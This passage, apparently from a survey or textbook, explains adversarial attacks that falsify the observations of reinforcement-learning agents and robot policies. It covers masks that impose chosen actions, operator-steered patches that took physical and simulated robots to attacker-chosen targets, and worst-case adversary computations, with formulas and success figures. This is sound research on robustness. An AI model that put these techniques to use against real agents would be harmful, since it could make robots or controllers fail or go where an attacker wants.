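The remaining errors may be the most damaging to the attack. As with the enchanting attack, actions are hardest to impose when the victim strongly prefers a different one, and this tends to happen at the moments that decide the score. One wrong action can also bring the victim to a state that the target policy seldom saw in training, where the target policy chooses poorly and imposing its actions no longer helps. An attack success rate weights every step equally, so it can be high even when the overall behavior goes wrong.

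### Attacking without the victim's weights

CopyCAT's main results assume white-box access. In a preliminary black-box experiment, the attacker could query the victim but not see its weights. It also had four other DQN agents trained by the same algorithm, and it fitted masks to random weighted mixtures of their outputs, hoping that a mask that fooled every mixture would also fool the victim. For each action, it made 100 masks from different random starts and kept the one that worked best on the victim. In these trials, the three earlier frames carried random masks, as they would in a real attack.

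Masks made with substitute agents worked on Air Raid, the only game for which Hussenot and colleagues report this test, but less well than masks made with the victim's weights. The researchers expected difficulty because two agents trained by the same algorithm can score equally well and still choose quite different actions on the same screens, and a targeted mask has to make the victim choose one particular action. They suggest training the substitutes to imitate the victim instead.

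They also tested whether universal masks work beyond simple game screens. A mask fitted to 80 photographs made a standard image classifier label 88 percent of the unseen test photographs "tiger shark". The test involved no agent, so it is evidence that universal masks work on photographs, but not that they can control a robot that relies on a camera.

### One mask for a whole journey

CopyCAT switches between masks, whereas a universal perturbation in the strict sense is one fixed perturbation added to every observation, so the attacker makes no choices during the attack. *Manipulating Neural Policies with Adversarial Observations*, a related paper by Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin, found that a constant perturbation was enough to disrupt an agent.

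Ying, Qiaoben and colleagues (2022), in *Consistent Attack*, applied the idea to navigation. They attacked publicly released agents in Habitat, a simulator with several sets of indoor scenes. The agents find their way to a given point in a building using either a color camera or a depth camera, which records distances. The researchers computed the perturbations from the agents' own gradients, so the attack was white-box, and they tested it only in simulation. They suggest that a patch stuck on the sensor could have the same effect, but they didn't try one.

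A constant mask $\delta$ makes the effect of an attack easy to write down. A victim with policy $\pi$ that sees $s+\delta$ behaves exactly like an undisturbed agent with the policy

$$\pi_\delta(a|s)=\pi(a|s+\delta).$$

This is a simple case of a *composite policy*, the victim's policy combined with the attacker's falsification. The attacker can adjust $\delta$ much as a training algorithm adjusts an agent's weights, except that it pushes the return down. Let $J_\delta$ be the victim's expected return under the mask. Ying and colleagues derive its gradient:

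$$\nabla_\delta J_\delta=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\delta,\;a\sim\pi(\cdot|s+\delta)}\Big[Q_\delta(s,a)\,\nabla_\delta\log\pi(a|s+\delta)\Big].$$

Here $d_\delta$ is the distribution of states that the victim visits under the mask, with later visits discounted, and $Q_\delta$ is the expected return after each action if the mask stays on. Moving $\delta$ against this gradient makes the victim less likely to take actions that lead to high returns.

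The formula shows two weaknesses in the usual method for images, which collects a set of pictures and looks for a mask that changes the label on as many as possible. When applied to an agent, that method uses states from undisturbed journeys, although the mask will send the victim elsewhere. It also gives every decision equal weight, although a wrong turn at a doorway may matter far more than one in an empty room. Ying and colleagues therefore collect new journeys each time they update the mask and weight each action by the return that followed it. A second version of their attack needs to know only whether the victim reached its destination. It lowers the probability of the actions in successful journeys and does not use failed ones.

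Without an attack, the depth-camera agent reached its goal in 92 percent of 994 episodes in the Gibson scenes. After five sample journeys each, the usual method reduced this to 44 percent, the return-based mask to 9 percent and the arrival-based mask to 5 percent. The return-based and arrival-based masks outperformed the usual method less consistently elsewhere. In the small Habitat test set, all three masks left the depth agent's success rate just under half. With 15 sample journeys, the return-based mask cut this to 16 percent, while the other two barely improved. Against color-camera agents, the usual method already held success to 13 percent or less in all three sets of scenes, so the other masks had little room to improve on it.

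These attacks stop the victim from reaching its goal but don't control where it ends up. The gradient formula holds for any reward, so an attacker could in principle use it to raise the return for reaching a place it chooses. Ying and colleagues did not try this. A constant mask would also be awkward for steering, because the attacker can't change it when the victim takes a wrong turn.

### Robots that learned by imitation

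Many current robot policies learn without a reward. In behavior cloning, a network learns from recorded demonstrations to reproduce a human operator's actions. The resulting policy still maps observations to actions, so an attacker can falsify its observations in the same way, although its training defines no return for the attacker to lower.

Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, tested universal perturbations on five kinds of behavior-cloned policy. The policies controlled a simulated robot arm that had to lift a cube, move a can into a bin, or fit a square nut over a rod. For each policy, the researchers looked for the single mask that most increased its training loss, averaged over the demonstrations. The mask covered both camera views and could change each pixel by up to 16 gray levels out of 256. The table gives each policy's success rate before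 and during the white-box attack, as a percentage of 150 runs.

| Policy | Lift the cube | Move the can | Fit the nut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla BC (outputs one action directly) | 97 → 7 | 76 → 0 | 50 → 0 |
| LSTM-GMM (adds memory and several candidate actions) | 95 → 0 | 90 → 5 | 51 → 0 |
| Implicit BC (scores sampled actions and takes the best) | 76 → 69 | 2 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| Diffusion Policy (refines random noise into actions) | 100 → 47 | 97 → 0 | 96 → 1 |
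| VQ-BET (chooses from a learned set of action codes) | 100 → 41 | 97 → 1 | 59 → 2 |

Kalra and colleagues conclude that implicit behavior cloning is the most robust, but only the cube task supports this. On the other two tasks it hardly ever succeeded even without an attack, so an attack could barely lower its success rate. The figures for Diffusion Policy and VQ-BET on the cube are also uncertain, with standard deviations of about 35 percentage points across three random seeds.

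The researchers then applied masks made for one kind of policy to another, without access to the second policy's weights. On the can task, a mask made for Diffusion Policy cut the success rate of vanilla behavior cloning to 1 percent, while random noise of the same size left it at 72 percent. All five policies use the same type of image-processing network, which may be why the masks transfer, though Kalra and colleagues leave the cause open. Transfer was weak on the cube task. The headline figure for that task, an 88 percent reduction, comes from the LSTM-GMM policy, whose success rate fell from 95 to 11 percent. Random noise alone lowered it to 41 percent, so much of the drop was not specific to the transferred mask. On the nut task, Diffusion Policy still succeeded at least 87 percent of the time against masks made for other kinds of policy.

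Like the navigation attacks, these masks only cause failure. A robot arm that drops a can has not followed anyone's instructions.

### Pushing one part of an action into a range

*SEBA* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) came closer to steering and did not need white-box access. The victim agents controlled simulated bodies, such as a running cheetah and a walker, from camera images. Each action is several numbers between −1 and 1, so the attacker can't prepare one mask per action as it can for a joystick.

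SEBA trains a neural network that outputs a perturbation for each frame it receives. Unlike a CopyCAT mask, the perturbation changes from frame to frame, but most of the work is again done in advance, and the attacker sends the victim no queries during the attack. Since the attacker can't compute gradients through the victim, it trains a second network, the shadow critic, to predict the victim's return from the falsified image and the action the victim took. The critic's gradients show how to change the image. A third network is trained to distinguish false frames from true ones, which pushes the perturbations to look natural, and a learned world model supplies simulated experience. Training took 160,000 environment steps and 800,000 queries to the victim. The attacker has only black-box access, but that access is broad, because it also observes rewards and can practice on the same agent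 it will attack.

SEBA normally lowers the victim's return. Huang, Jin and colleagues also trained a version to keep one component of the victim's action within a chosen range, such as 0.3 to 0.5, while changing no pixel by more than 8 gray levels. This version succeeded in 91 to 99 percent of cases across five tasks, compared with 37 to 77 percent for PGD, despite PGD's white-box access.

Each range covers a tenth of the possible values, so an agent acting at random would land in it about 10 percent of the time. The comparison doesn't include a rate for the unattacked victim, which is trained and might already spend much of its time in that range. The attack also controls only one of the six numbers the cheetah sets at each step, which isn't enough to determine which way it runs. To make the cheetah follow a target policy, the attacker would have to control all six and change them from moment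 to moment. The experiment did not test this.

### Taking over a diffusion policy

In *Test-time Adversarial Takeover*, Yin, Chai and colleagues (2026) reused CopyCAT's approach of switching between prepared perturbations to drive robots to places the attacker chose. They attacked diffusion policies, which start from random numbers and refine them in several steps into a short sequence of movements. The camera image guides every refinement step. The policies had learned from demonstrations, as in the work of Kalra and colleagues.

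When Yin and colleagues raised the number of refinement steps from 3 to 20 in a task where the robot pushes a T-shaped block, the attack shifted the robot's planned movements slightly more. The perturbation changes the image features that guide the refinement, so each step works toward the wrong result. Kalra and colleagues had offered much the same explanation for the weakness of Diffusion Policy in their experiments.

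Yin and colleagues first tried what they call target-policy matching. They moved the goal in the scene, asked the victim what it would do there, and looked for a perturbation that would make it do the same with the goal in its original place:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{o}\,\big\|\pi(o\text{ with }\delta)-\pi(o^{\text{shift}})\big\|_2^2 .$$

Here $o$ is an ordinary observation and $o^{\text{shift}}$ is the observation with the goal moved. All 40 attempts on each of four tasks failed.

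They traced the failure to two causes in the block-pushing task. The victim had seen only one goal in its demonstrations. When the researchers moved the goal in four directions without attacking the victim, it failed all 40 times and planned nearly the same movements each time. A perturbation that matched those movements perfectly would therefore not have steered the victim anywhere new.

The other cause is drift. Small errors accumulate because a perturbation held throughout an attack can't respond to what the robot has done. To isolate this effect, the researchers took perturbations that did push the robot in a chosen direction and compared two ways of using them over 150 steps. The robot strayed further and further from its line when they held one perturbation constant, but stayed close to it in all four directions when a person watched the robot and switched between perturbations.

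Yin and colleagues go too far in concluding that matching a target policy is fundamentally unsuited to steering a robot. Their version failed because its target actions came from a victim that didn't know how to reach the new goal, and because it couldn't react once the attack had started. CopyCAT also matches a target policy but has neither problem, because the attacker supplies a competent policy that uses the true state to choose a mask at every step.

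### An operator at the controls

The successful attack gives up on copying any policy. The attacker prepares four perturbations, each a square patch covering a quarter of the image, and fits each one to push the victim's movements in a single direction:

$$\max_{\|\delta_c\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \sigma_c\,\mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\hat a_{k,d_c}(o,\delta_c)\Big].$$

For a command $c$ such as "left", $d_c$ is the axis of movement, $\sigma_c$ is +1 or −1 depending on the direction along that axis, and $\hat a_{k,d_c}$ is the movement the victim plans along it at step $k$ of $H$. The patch only has to push the robot in the right direction on average, not produce an exact movement. During the attack, a human operator watches the robot and chooses which patch to show, if any. When the operator stops showing patches, the victim returns to its own task.

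Four of the researchers acted as operators, and each made ten attempts at every task, steering toward a target that the victim policy had no information about. For policies that use a refinement method called flow matching, the third column of the table shows how often a patch shifted the planned movements in the intended direction.

| Task | Where it ran | Patch pushes the right way | Target-policy matching | Operator with patches |
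|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block | 2D simulation | 99% | 0 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Deliver a package by drone | Simulation | 100% | 0 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Navigate a home | Simulation | 70% | 0 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Navigate a corridor | Physical wheeled robot | 97% | 0 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

All 40 attempts succeeded, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 91 to 100 percent for the success rate. Operators who had not designed the attack might do less well. The result is still much more direct evidence of steering than the enchanting attack provided, because the researchers placed the targets away from the victim's own goal and counted a success only when the robot reached the target.

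The home-navigation result is the most surprising. The operators never failed, even though the patch shifted the robot's movements the right way only 70 percent of the time, and a patch with no effect on direction would do so about half the time. In CopyCAT's Atari games, matching 85 percent of the target's actions was not enough. The difference is probably that mistakes are easier to undo in navigation. A robot that turns the wrong way in a living room can turn back, so the operator only has to be right more often than wrong, while a wrong move in Space Invaders can permanently lose a life.

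The attacker's control also depends on the size of the perturbation. In the block-pushing task, a patch covering 2.8 percent of the image shifted movements in the intended direction 79 percent of the time, but too slightly for the operator to steer. With a patch covering 11 percent, the operator could steer but found it difficult to finish the task. The main experiments used patches that covered a quarter of the image and changed pixels by up to a quarter of the brightness range, which a person looking at the camera feed would easily see.

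Four directions are enough for these tasks because in each one the attacker moves something in two dimensions. An arm that must also lift, rotate and grip would need more patches and a more skilled operator. Yin and colleagues did not test such an arm.

The attack is white-box because the attacker needed the victim's weights to prepare the patches. On the physical robot, the researchers digitally inserted the patches into the camera images before they reached the policy. The experiment therefore shows that the attack works despite the delays, changing light and imperfect movement of a real machine. Yin and colleagues leave to future work whether an attacker could do the same by holding a printed patch in front of the camera.

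## The state-adversarial decision process and the best attack on a fixed policy

The people who drove the robots for Yin and colleagues chose each patch by eye. Their success shows how well one method worked, but not what the best possible attacker could do to the same victim with the same perturbation budget. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), which can be used to find that best attack. The attacker in the paper only tries to lower the victim's return, but a small change to the model makes the attacker steer the victim toward a chosen state.

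### Adding an adversary to the decision process

An SA-MDP has the states, actions, transition function, reward and discount factor of an ordinary MDP, plus the perturbation set $B(s)$. The adversary is a function $\nu$ that picks a false state $\nu(s)$ from $B(s)$ for each true state $s$. The victim draws its action from $\pi(\cdot|\nu(s))$, but the environment transitions from the true state $s$. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a car that plans its route from a slightly wrong GPS position and hits a wall.

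In this model, $\nu$ depends only on the current state and never changes. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because the state can include anything else that matters to the attack, such as the number of steps left in an enchanting attack or the false frames still in the victim's memory in CopyCAT.

In a partially observable MDP, the agent's observation can also differ from the true state, but the errors follow fixed probabilities, so the agent can learn them and allow for them. In an SA-MDP, the adversary tailors the errors to the victim's policy.

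With an adversary in place of a constant mask, the composite policy becomes

$$(\pi\circ\nu)(a|s)=\pi(a|\nu(s)).$$

The usual Bellman equation for this policy gives the victim's expected return under attack:

$$V^{\pi\circ\nu}(s)=\sum_a \pi(a|\nu(s))\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V^{\pi\circ\nu}(s')\big].$$

### Finding the worst adversary

The worst adversary for a given victim is the one that leaves it with the lowest expected return from every state. Its choice in one state does not restrict its choices in others, so it can simply pick the most damaging member of $B(s)$ in each:

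$$V_{\min}(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_a \pi(a|\hat s)\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V_{\min}(s')\big].$$

The unknown values appear on both sides of the equation, so the attacker solves it iteratively. It starts with any guess for the values, computes the right-hand side with that guess, and uses the result as the next guess.

This works because the right-hand side is a *contraction*, meaning that it brings any two guesses closer together. Suppose two guesses differ by at most $d$ in any state. For a given false observation, the immediate rewards are the same under both guesses, and the future values are averages of the guesses multiplied by $\gamma$, so the two results differ by at most $\gamma d$. Taking the minimum over the false observations can't widen this gap, just as the cheapest items in two shops must cost within a dollar of each other if every item in one shop costs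 within a dollar of the same item in the other.

Each repetition therefore multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so only one set of values satisfies the equation, and the calculation converges to it from any starting guess. With $\gamma=0.99$, about 460 repetitions cut the error a hundredfold.

### Three states and two actions

Zhang and colleagues use a small example to show how much an attack changes the best policy. In each of three states, $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$, the agent can stay or move to the next, with $S_3$ leading back to $S_1$. It earns 1 for leaving $S_1$, 1 for each step it stays in $S_2$ or $S_3$, and 0 otherwise. These transitions match the paper's results, unlike those listed in its appendix. The discount factor is 0.99, so earning 1 on every step forever is worth 100.

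Without an attack, the best policy is to leave $S_1$ and then stay put, which has a value of 100 from any state. An adversary that can show the agent any of the three states at any time can reduce this policy's value to 0. In $S_1$ the adversary shows $S_2$, so the agent stays and earns nothing. In $S_2$ and $S_3$ it shows $S_1$, so the agent moves on and again earns nothing.

The attack can't affect an agent that ignores its observations and chooses each action by coin flip. The agent earns a reward half the time in every state, so its policy has a value of 50 with or without the attack. The table gives the value of several policies under the worst adversary. The last two rows are not in the paper but follow from the same equation.

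| Policy | Starting in $S_1$ | Starting in $S_2$ | Starting in $S_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave $S_1$, stay in $S_2$ and $S_3$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Stay with probability 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Stay with probability 0.95 | 59.3 | 70.3 | 65.3 |

In an ordinary MDP, an agent never needs to randomize, because it knows its state and can take the best action there. Under attack, the same observation can come from states that call for different actions, but a deterministic policy must take the same action whenever it sees that observation. Of the eight deterministic policies in this example, the six that respond to the observation have zero value, since the adversary can always trigger the wrong response. The other two are "always stay" and "always move on". Each does worse than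 the coin flip from at least one starting state, so deterministic policies do not suffice here.

Allowing random policies doesn't guarantee an optimal one either. An optimal policy must do at least as well as every other policy from every starting state. To match "always stay" from $S_2$ and $S_3$, it must earn a reward on every step there, whatever the adversary shows. The adversary can show $S_1$, so the agent must always stay when it sees $S_1$. But then an agent that starts in $S_1$ never leaves and earns nothing, while the coin flip earns 50. So no stationary policy, one that depends only on the current observation and does not change over time, is optimal from every starting state.

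The result depends on requiring one policy to be best from every state. If the agent always starts in $S_1$, a designer can compare policies by their value there, and staying with probability 0.9 beats 0.95. Zhang and colleagues suggest using another definition of optimality or giving the agent a memory. Memory would help a lot in this example if the agent could also see its rewards. The agent could stay once, and if it earned nothing, it would know it was in $S_1$ and could leave. It could then stay put from then on. This policy would be worth 99 from $S_1$ and 100 from the other states despite the attack.

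The example is extreme because the adversary can show the agent anything, so the observations carry no information. With a smaller perturbation set, the agent can still learn something from its observations. Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound on how much an attack can reduce the return of a policy that acts similarly on nearby observations. This bound is the basis for policy smoothing.

### The attacker's own decision problem

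The victim's side of the problem is hard, but the attacker's is an ordinary MDP as long as the victim's policy is fixed. From the attacker's point of view, the victim is part of the environment. The attacker sees the true state $s$, and its action is the false observation $\hat s$ it chooses from $B(s)$. The next state then follows with probability

$$\hat T(s'|s,\hat s)=\sum_a\pi(a|\hat s)\,T(s'|s,a).$$

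If the attacker's reward is the negative of the victim's, the best policy in this new MDP is the worst-case adversary for the victim. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic, so the attacker needs neither memory nor randomness, although the victim may need both to resist it. The attacker has this advantage because only it sees the true state.

Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, had already described the attack as an MDP in which the attacker defines its own reward. They mention attackers that lower the victim's return, guide it to specific states, or make a controlled system oscillate.

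To steer the victim into a set of target states $G$, the attacker can give itself a reward of 1 on arrival and nothing before. Let $U(s)$ be the value of state $s$ to this attacker, with $U(s)=1$ in the target states. Everywhere else,

$$U(s)=\gamma\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_a\pi(a|\hat s)\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,U(s').$$

The contraction argument applies as before, with a maximum in place of the minimum. The calculation doesn't use the victim's reward, so the attacker needs to know how the victim responds to observations but not what it was trained to do. If $\gamma$ is 1, $U(s)$ is the highest probability of ever reaching the target from $s$ under any attack within the budget. The contraction argument then fails, but the calculation still converges to $U$ if the value of every state other than the target starts at zero.

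The attacker can also use the same equation to identify states from which it can't succeed. If $U(s)=0$, no attack within the budget can bring the victim from $s$ to the target. An enchanting attacker can't know this in advance, because it plans as if it could impose any move on the victim.

### Learning the attack by trial and error

Few attackers can write down the transition function of a video game or a walking robot, but an attacker facing an MDP can instead train with any reinforcement-learning algorithm, as the victim did. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) did this in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, with an attack now known as SA-RL. A neural network receives the true state and outputs a perturbation, which the attacker trims to fit within $B(s)$. The victim acts on the perturbed observation, and the attacker receives the negative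 of the victim's reward. Over many episodes, a standard training algorithm called PPO adjusts the attacker's network to increase the attacker's total reward.

SA-RL is a black-box attack because the attacker can run it without the victim's weights, though the attacker still needs the true states, the rewards and many practice runs against the victim.

In a small grid world, the researchers showed that an agent can be open to attack even without a neural network. Their agent used a table that listed the best action for every cell, and it reached its goal easily. But an adversary that could shift the agent's observed position by one cell in any of four directions made it run into a trap repeatedly. The policy itself was vulnerable because the best move in one cell can be disastrous in a neighboring cell.

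They then computed a policy with memory for the same grid, and it earned a nearly perfect reward. However, it only had to withstand that one fixed adversary, and an adversary that adapted to the new policy might do more damage.

The larger tests used simulated bodies that earn reward mainly by moving forward. A four-legged body called Ant had an average return of 5,687 without an attack. The strongest earlier attack reduced this to 268, and the body more or less stopped moving. SA-RL reduced it to −872, and the researchers show the body moving in the opposite direction. For both attacks, they report the best of several training settings, averaged over 50 episodes.

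The attacker hadn't chosen a direction, but a victim rewarded for moving forward earns the least by moving backward. The result is therefore indirect evidence that false observations can control where such a victim goes, not only whether it moves. Zhang and colleagues did not test a reward for reaching a chosen place. Such a reward would be harder to learn from, because the attacker would receive nothing until the victim first reached the target by chance, whereas the victim's own reward gives feedback at every step.

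The learned attack, SA-RL, is called "optimal" only in quotation marks. The theory guarantees that a worst adversary exists, but a neural network trained by trial and error may not find it. The worst adversary does at least as much damage as SA-RL, so the agent's true worst-case reward may be lower than its reward under SA-RL.

### Searching over actions instead of images

SA-RL has to output a complete false observation, which is 111 numbers for Ant but a whole image for an Atari agent. Russo and Proutiere avoided generating images in Pong by describing the screen with four numbers, the two coordinates of the ball and the heights of the two paddles. Their attacker could change one of these by one pixel per step, for example by drawing a paddle slightly too high. After about 500 practice games, the victim's score had fallen from the maximum to near the lowest possible. The method requires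 someone who knows the game well enough to pick the right numbers.

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, found a more general solution. A false image affects the game only through the victim's action, so two images that produce the same action are interchangeable. Their attack, called PA-AD, divides the work between a "director" and an "actor". The director learns by reinforcement learning which action the victim should take next. The actor then computes the false image that favors this action most:

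$$g(\hat a,s)=\arg\max_{\tilde s\in B(s)}\Big(\pi(\hat a|\tilde s)-\max_{a\neq\hat a}\pi(a|\tilde s)\Big).$$

Here $\hat a$ is the action the director chooses and $\tilde s$ is the false image. This is a targeted attack of the kind that works on image classifiers, and it requires the victim's weights. In an Atari game, the director chooses among at most 18 actions instead of all the images within the perturbation budget.

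Sun and colleagues prove that this shortcut still yields the worst possible adversary if the director learns the best policy and the actor always finds the best image. For a victim that samples its actions from a probability distribution, the director chooses a direction in which to shift the probabilities, and the actor shifts them as far that way as the budget allows. In practice, the actor's search is approximate and the director may not learn the best policy, so the proof does not guarantee that every attack the method produces is the worst possible.

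The enchanting attack divided the work in a similar way, but its planning assumed that the victim would take every planned action. PA-AD's director trains on the actions the victim actually takes, so it learns which actions the actor can impose and in which situations. PA-AD also doesn't need a model that predicts future screens.

The table shows scores for DQN agents, averaged over 1,000 games. The "best step-by-step attack" is the strongest of four attacks that choose each perturbation without planning ahead. SA-RL and PA-AD trained for the same number of steps.

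| Game | Budget | No attack | Random noise | Best step-by-step attack | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | 21 | −14 | 20 | −21 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 44,725 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 95 | 52 | 94 | 19 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 34 | 12 | 34 | 9 |
| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 8,177 | 2,337 | 8,152 | 2,304 |

SA-RL did little better than random noise, which shows how hard it is to learn whole images by trial and error. PA-AD did the most damage in every game, though its lead in Seaquest is far too small to be meaningful. All these budgets are so small that the changes would be lost in an 8-bit image.

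In simulated locomotion tasks, where observations are much smaller, SA-RL was more competitive with PA-AD. PA-AD reduced Ant's return to −2,580, but SA-RL reduced the average return of HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, to −660, compared with −356 under PA-AD.

The step-by-step attacks fall short because they select each action by its immediate effect. Some target the action with the lowest Q-value, but a Q-value is the expected return if the victim acts normally afterwards, and the attacker will in fact deceive it again. An action that looks harmless may lead to a state where the next deception does much more damage. Sun and colleagues give an example in which an attacker that plans ahead leads the victim into a trap, while a short-sighted attacker only keeps it from its best move at each step.

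Steering the victim to a chosen state requires the same kind of planning, so PA-AD should work for that too. The argument that two images are interchangeable if they produce the same action doesn't depend on the attacker's goal, so the director could train on a reward for reaching the chosen state. Sun and colleagues tested only attacks that lower the victim's return.

### A corridor with seven cells

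In a corridor with cells numbered 1 to 7, stopping the agent takes a much smaller perturbation budget than steering it to a chosen cell. The agent has learned to walk to cell 4 and stay there, so it moves right in cells 1 to 3 and left in cells 5 to 7. The attacker can shift the agent's observed position by up to $k$ cells, so $B(s)$ contains the cells within $k$ of the true one.

The attacker can only induce actions that the policy would take at some state in $B(s)$. The table lists these actions for each cell.

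| True cell | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right, stay |
| 2 | right | right, stay | any |
| 3 | right, stay | any | any |
| 4 | any | any | any |
| 5 | stay, left | any | any |
| 6 | left | stay, left | any |
| 7 | left | left | stay, left |

The attacker needs only $k=1$ to keep the agent away from cell 4. When the agent reaches cell 3, the attacker shows it cell 4, and the agent stops there. If the agent earns reward only in cell 4, its return is zero, and a larger budget cannot lower it further.

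Leading the agent to cell 7 requires $k=3$, because the agent must move right from cell 6 and it moves right only when it sees cell 3 or lower. With $k=1$, it gets no further than cell 5, where the attacker can only make it stay or turn back. With $k=2$, it gets no further than cell 6. With $k=3$, the attacker can show it cell 3 while it is in cell 6 and then cell 4 when it arrives in cell 7, so it stops there.

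The equation for $U$ gives the same answer. If the target is cell 7, then $U$ is zero in cells 1 to 6 for $k=1$ and $k=2$. For $k=3$, it is $\gamma$ in cell 6, $\gamma^2$ in cell 5, and so on to $\gamma^6$ in cell 1. The attacker's chance of success rises from 0 at $k=2$ to 1 at $k=3$, but the victim's return is zero for all three values of $k$. Measuring only the return would therefore not distinguish an attacker who can only stop this agent short from one who can take it to the end of the corridor.

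Whether an attack succeeds depends as much on the destination as on the budget. Cell 5 is one step beyond the agent's goal, and a budget of $k=1$ is enough to lead the agent there. In general, an attacker can easily lead an agent to places where its usual behavior, or its behavior in nearby states, already takes it.

An agent with a neural network is often easier to steer than this corridor suggests. In the corridor, every false observation is a real cell, for which the agent learned a sensible action. A perturbed image within the budget usually doesn't correspond to any other real situation, and an undefended network may respond to it with an action that it would otherwise take only in very different states. In Pong, changing each pixel by 0.001 can change the agent's move, even though the change is too small to make one screen look like another.

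### Calculating the chance of reaching a state

*Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking* (Gross, Simão and colleagues, 2022) automates the corridor calculation for larger problems. Model checking examines all of a system's possible behavior to establish whether, or with what probability, it satisfies a logical statement, such as that a collision happens within 100 steps. The statement can also specify an order of events, such as a taxi driving to the gas station and then running out of fuel, which a reward based only on the current state can't express.

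For each true state, their method runs the victim's network on every observation in $B(s)$ and records the resulting actions. They call the resulting table, which is like the one for the corridor, a *permissive policy*. The program Storm then finds the highest probability of the chosen outcome when the attacker can pick any listed action in each state. The solution also specifies which false observation to show. In their own example, a line of five cells, a single false observation raises the probability of reaching the chosen cell from 0 to 1.

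The attacker has to know both the victim's network and the transition function. The victims in the experiments were DQN agents in several small simulated tasks. Every feature of the observation was a whole number, and the attacker could falsify one feature, such as the fuel level. In one task, a taxi never ran out of fuel with a passenger on board when there was no attack, but the attacker could make it certain to run out by changing the fuel reading by at most two units out of ten. In another task, falsifying the position of one obstacle by a single cell increased the probability of a collision by 0.86, to 0.87.

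Gross and colleagues also tried computing each perturbation with FGSM, but some of these attacks missed the danger that the exact method found. An attacker who chose the best false fuel readings could strand a passenger every time. When FGSM perturbed only the fuel reading, the chance of stranding a passenger rose to 0.25, and when it perturbed the whole observation, the chance stayed at zero. An evaluation that relied on the whole-observation attack would therefore have found no danger.

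The exact method can also prove that an attack is impossible. One of the taxi outcomes had zero probability under every attack on the chosen feature. A learned attack such as SA-RL or PA-AD can't prove this, because its failure may only mean that it was poorly trained.

To provide this certainty, the program has to build the whole model in memory. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022), which describes the underlying tool, reports its limits on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory. The agent's task was to avoid two moving obstacles on a grid. For a 10-by-10 grid, the full model has about 1.1 million states and 119 million transitions, and Storm ran out of memory. Fixing the agent's policy removes the choice of actions and leaves about 29 million transitions, which Storm could handle. With the policy fixed, it could also handle an 11-by-11 grid, but not a 12-by-12 one. An attacker's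 model keeps every action the attacker can produce, so it is usually larger than the fixed-policy model and runs out of memory sooner.

Another difficulty is that camera images allow too many possible observations for any program to run the victim's network on all of them. If an attacker can raise or lower each of 28,224 pixels by one gray level, there are about $3^{28{,}224}$ observations to try in each state, compared with at most five if it can change one whole-number feature by at most two.

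*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) applies the same tool to a model of intensive care that is small enough to check in full. But writing out all 47 clinical features of every state produced files of several gigabytes, and the model checkers ran out of memory before they could load them. Identifying each state by a single number instead solved the problem for this model, but larger environments still can't be checked exhaustively.

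## Attacks learned from a reward, from preferences or from demonstrations

With SA-RL and PA-AD, an attacker learns by trial and error instead of calculating every outcome. Both train the attacker on the victim's reward with its sign reversed, which doesn't help an attacker with a different goal. That attacker must specify its goal another way, by writing a reward function, judging which of two recorded behaviors is closer to what it wants, or supplying examples of the behavior it wants.

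### Rewarding the victim for the attacker's goal

In *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018) trained a network to perturb the victim's observations so that the victim's actions would maximize an arbitrary reward set by the attacker.

If a network with weights $\theta$ adds a perturbation $g_\theta(s)$ to each observation, the victim's policy $\pi$ becomes the composite policy $\pi(a|s+g_\theta(s))$. The attacker can train this composite policy like any other agent, except that the victim's weights stay frozen. The gradient has the same form as the one Ying and colleagues derived for a constant mask, with the network's output in place of the mask and the attacker's reward in place of the victim's. It contains the term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a|s+g_\theta(s))$, so an attacker who uses this gradient needs white-box access to $\pi$.

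A reward can express many goals that a target screen can't, such as keeping a drone below a certain height for its whole flight. But someone has to write the reward, and one given only for complete success is hard to learn from. Rewarding partial progress makes learning easier, but the attacker may then learn to collect those partial rewards without ever achieving the goal.

### Learning what the attacker wants from comparisons

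It is often easier to recognize a behavior than to define it. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RAT*, therefore learned the attacker's goal from preference labels. A judge looks at two short recordings of an agent, $\sigma^0$ and $\sigma^1$, and says which is closer to the wanted behavior. A reward model $\hat r$ then learns to predict these judgments:

$$P[\sigma^0\succ\sigma^1]=\frac{\exp\sum_t\hat r(s_t^0,a_t^0)}{\exp\sum_t\hat r(s_t^0,a_t^0)+\exp\sum_t\hat r(s_t^1,a_t^1)}.$$

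If the model gives the first recording a total reward 2 points higher than the second, it predicts about an 88 percent chance that the judge will prefer the first. Training adjusts the rewards until these predictions fit the labels.

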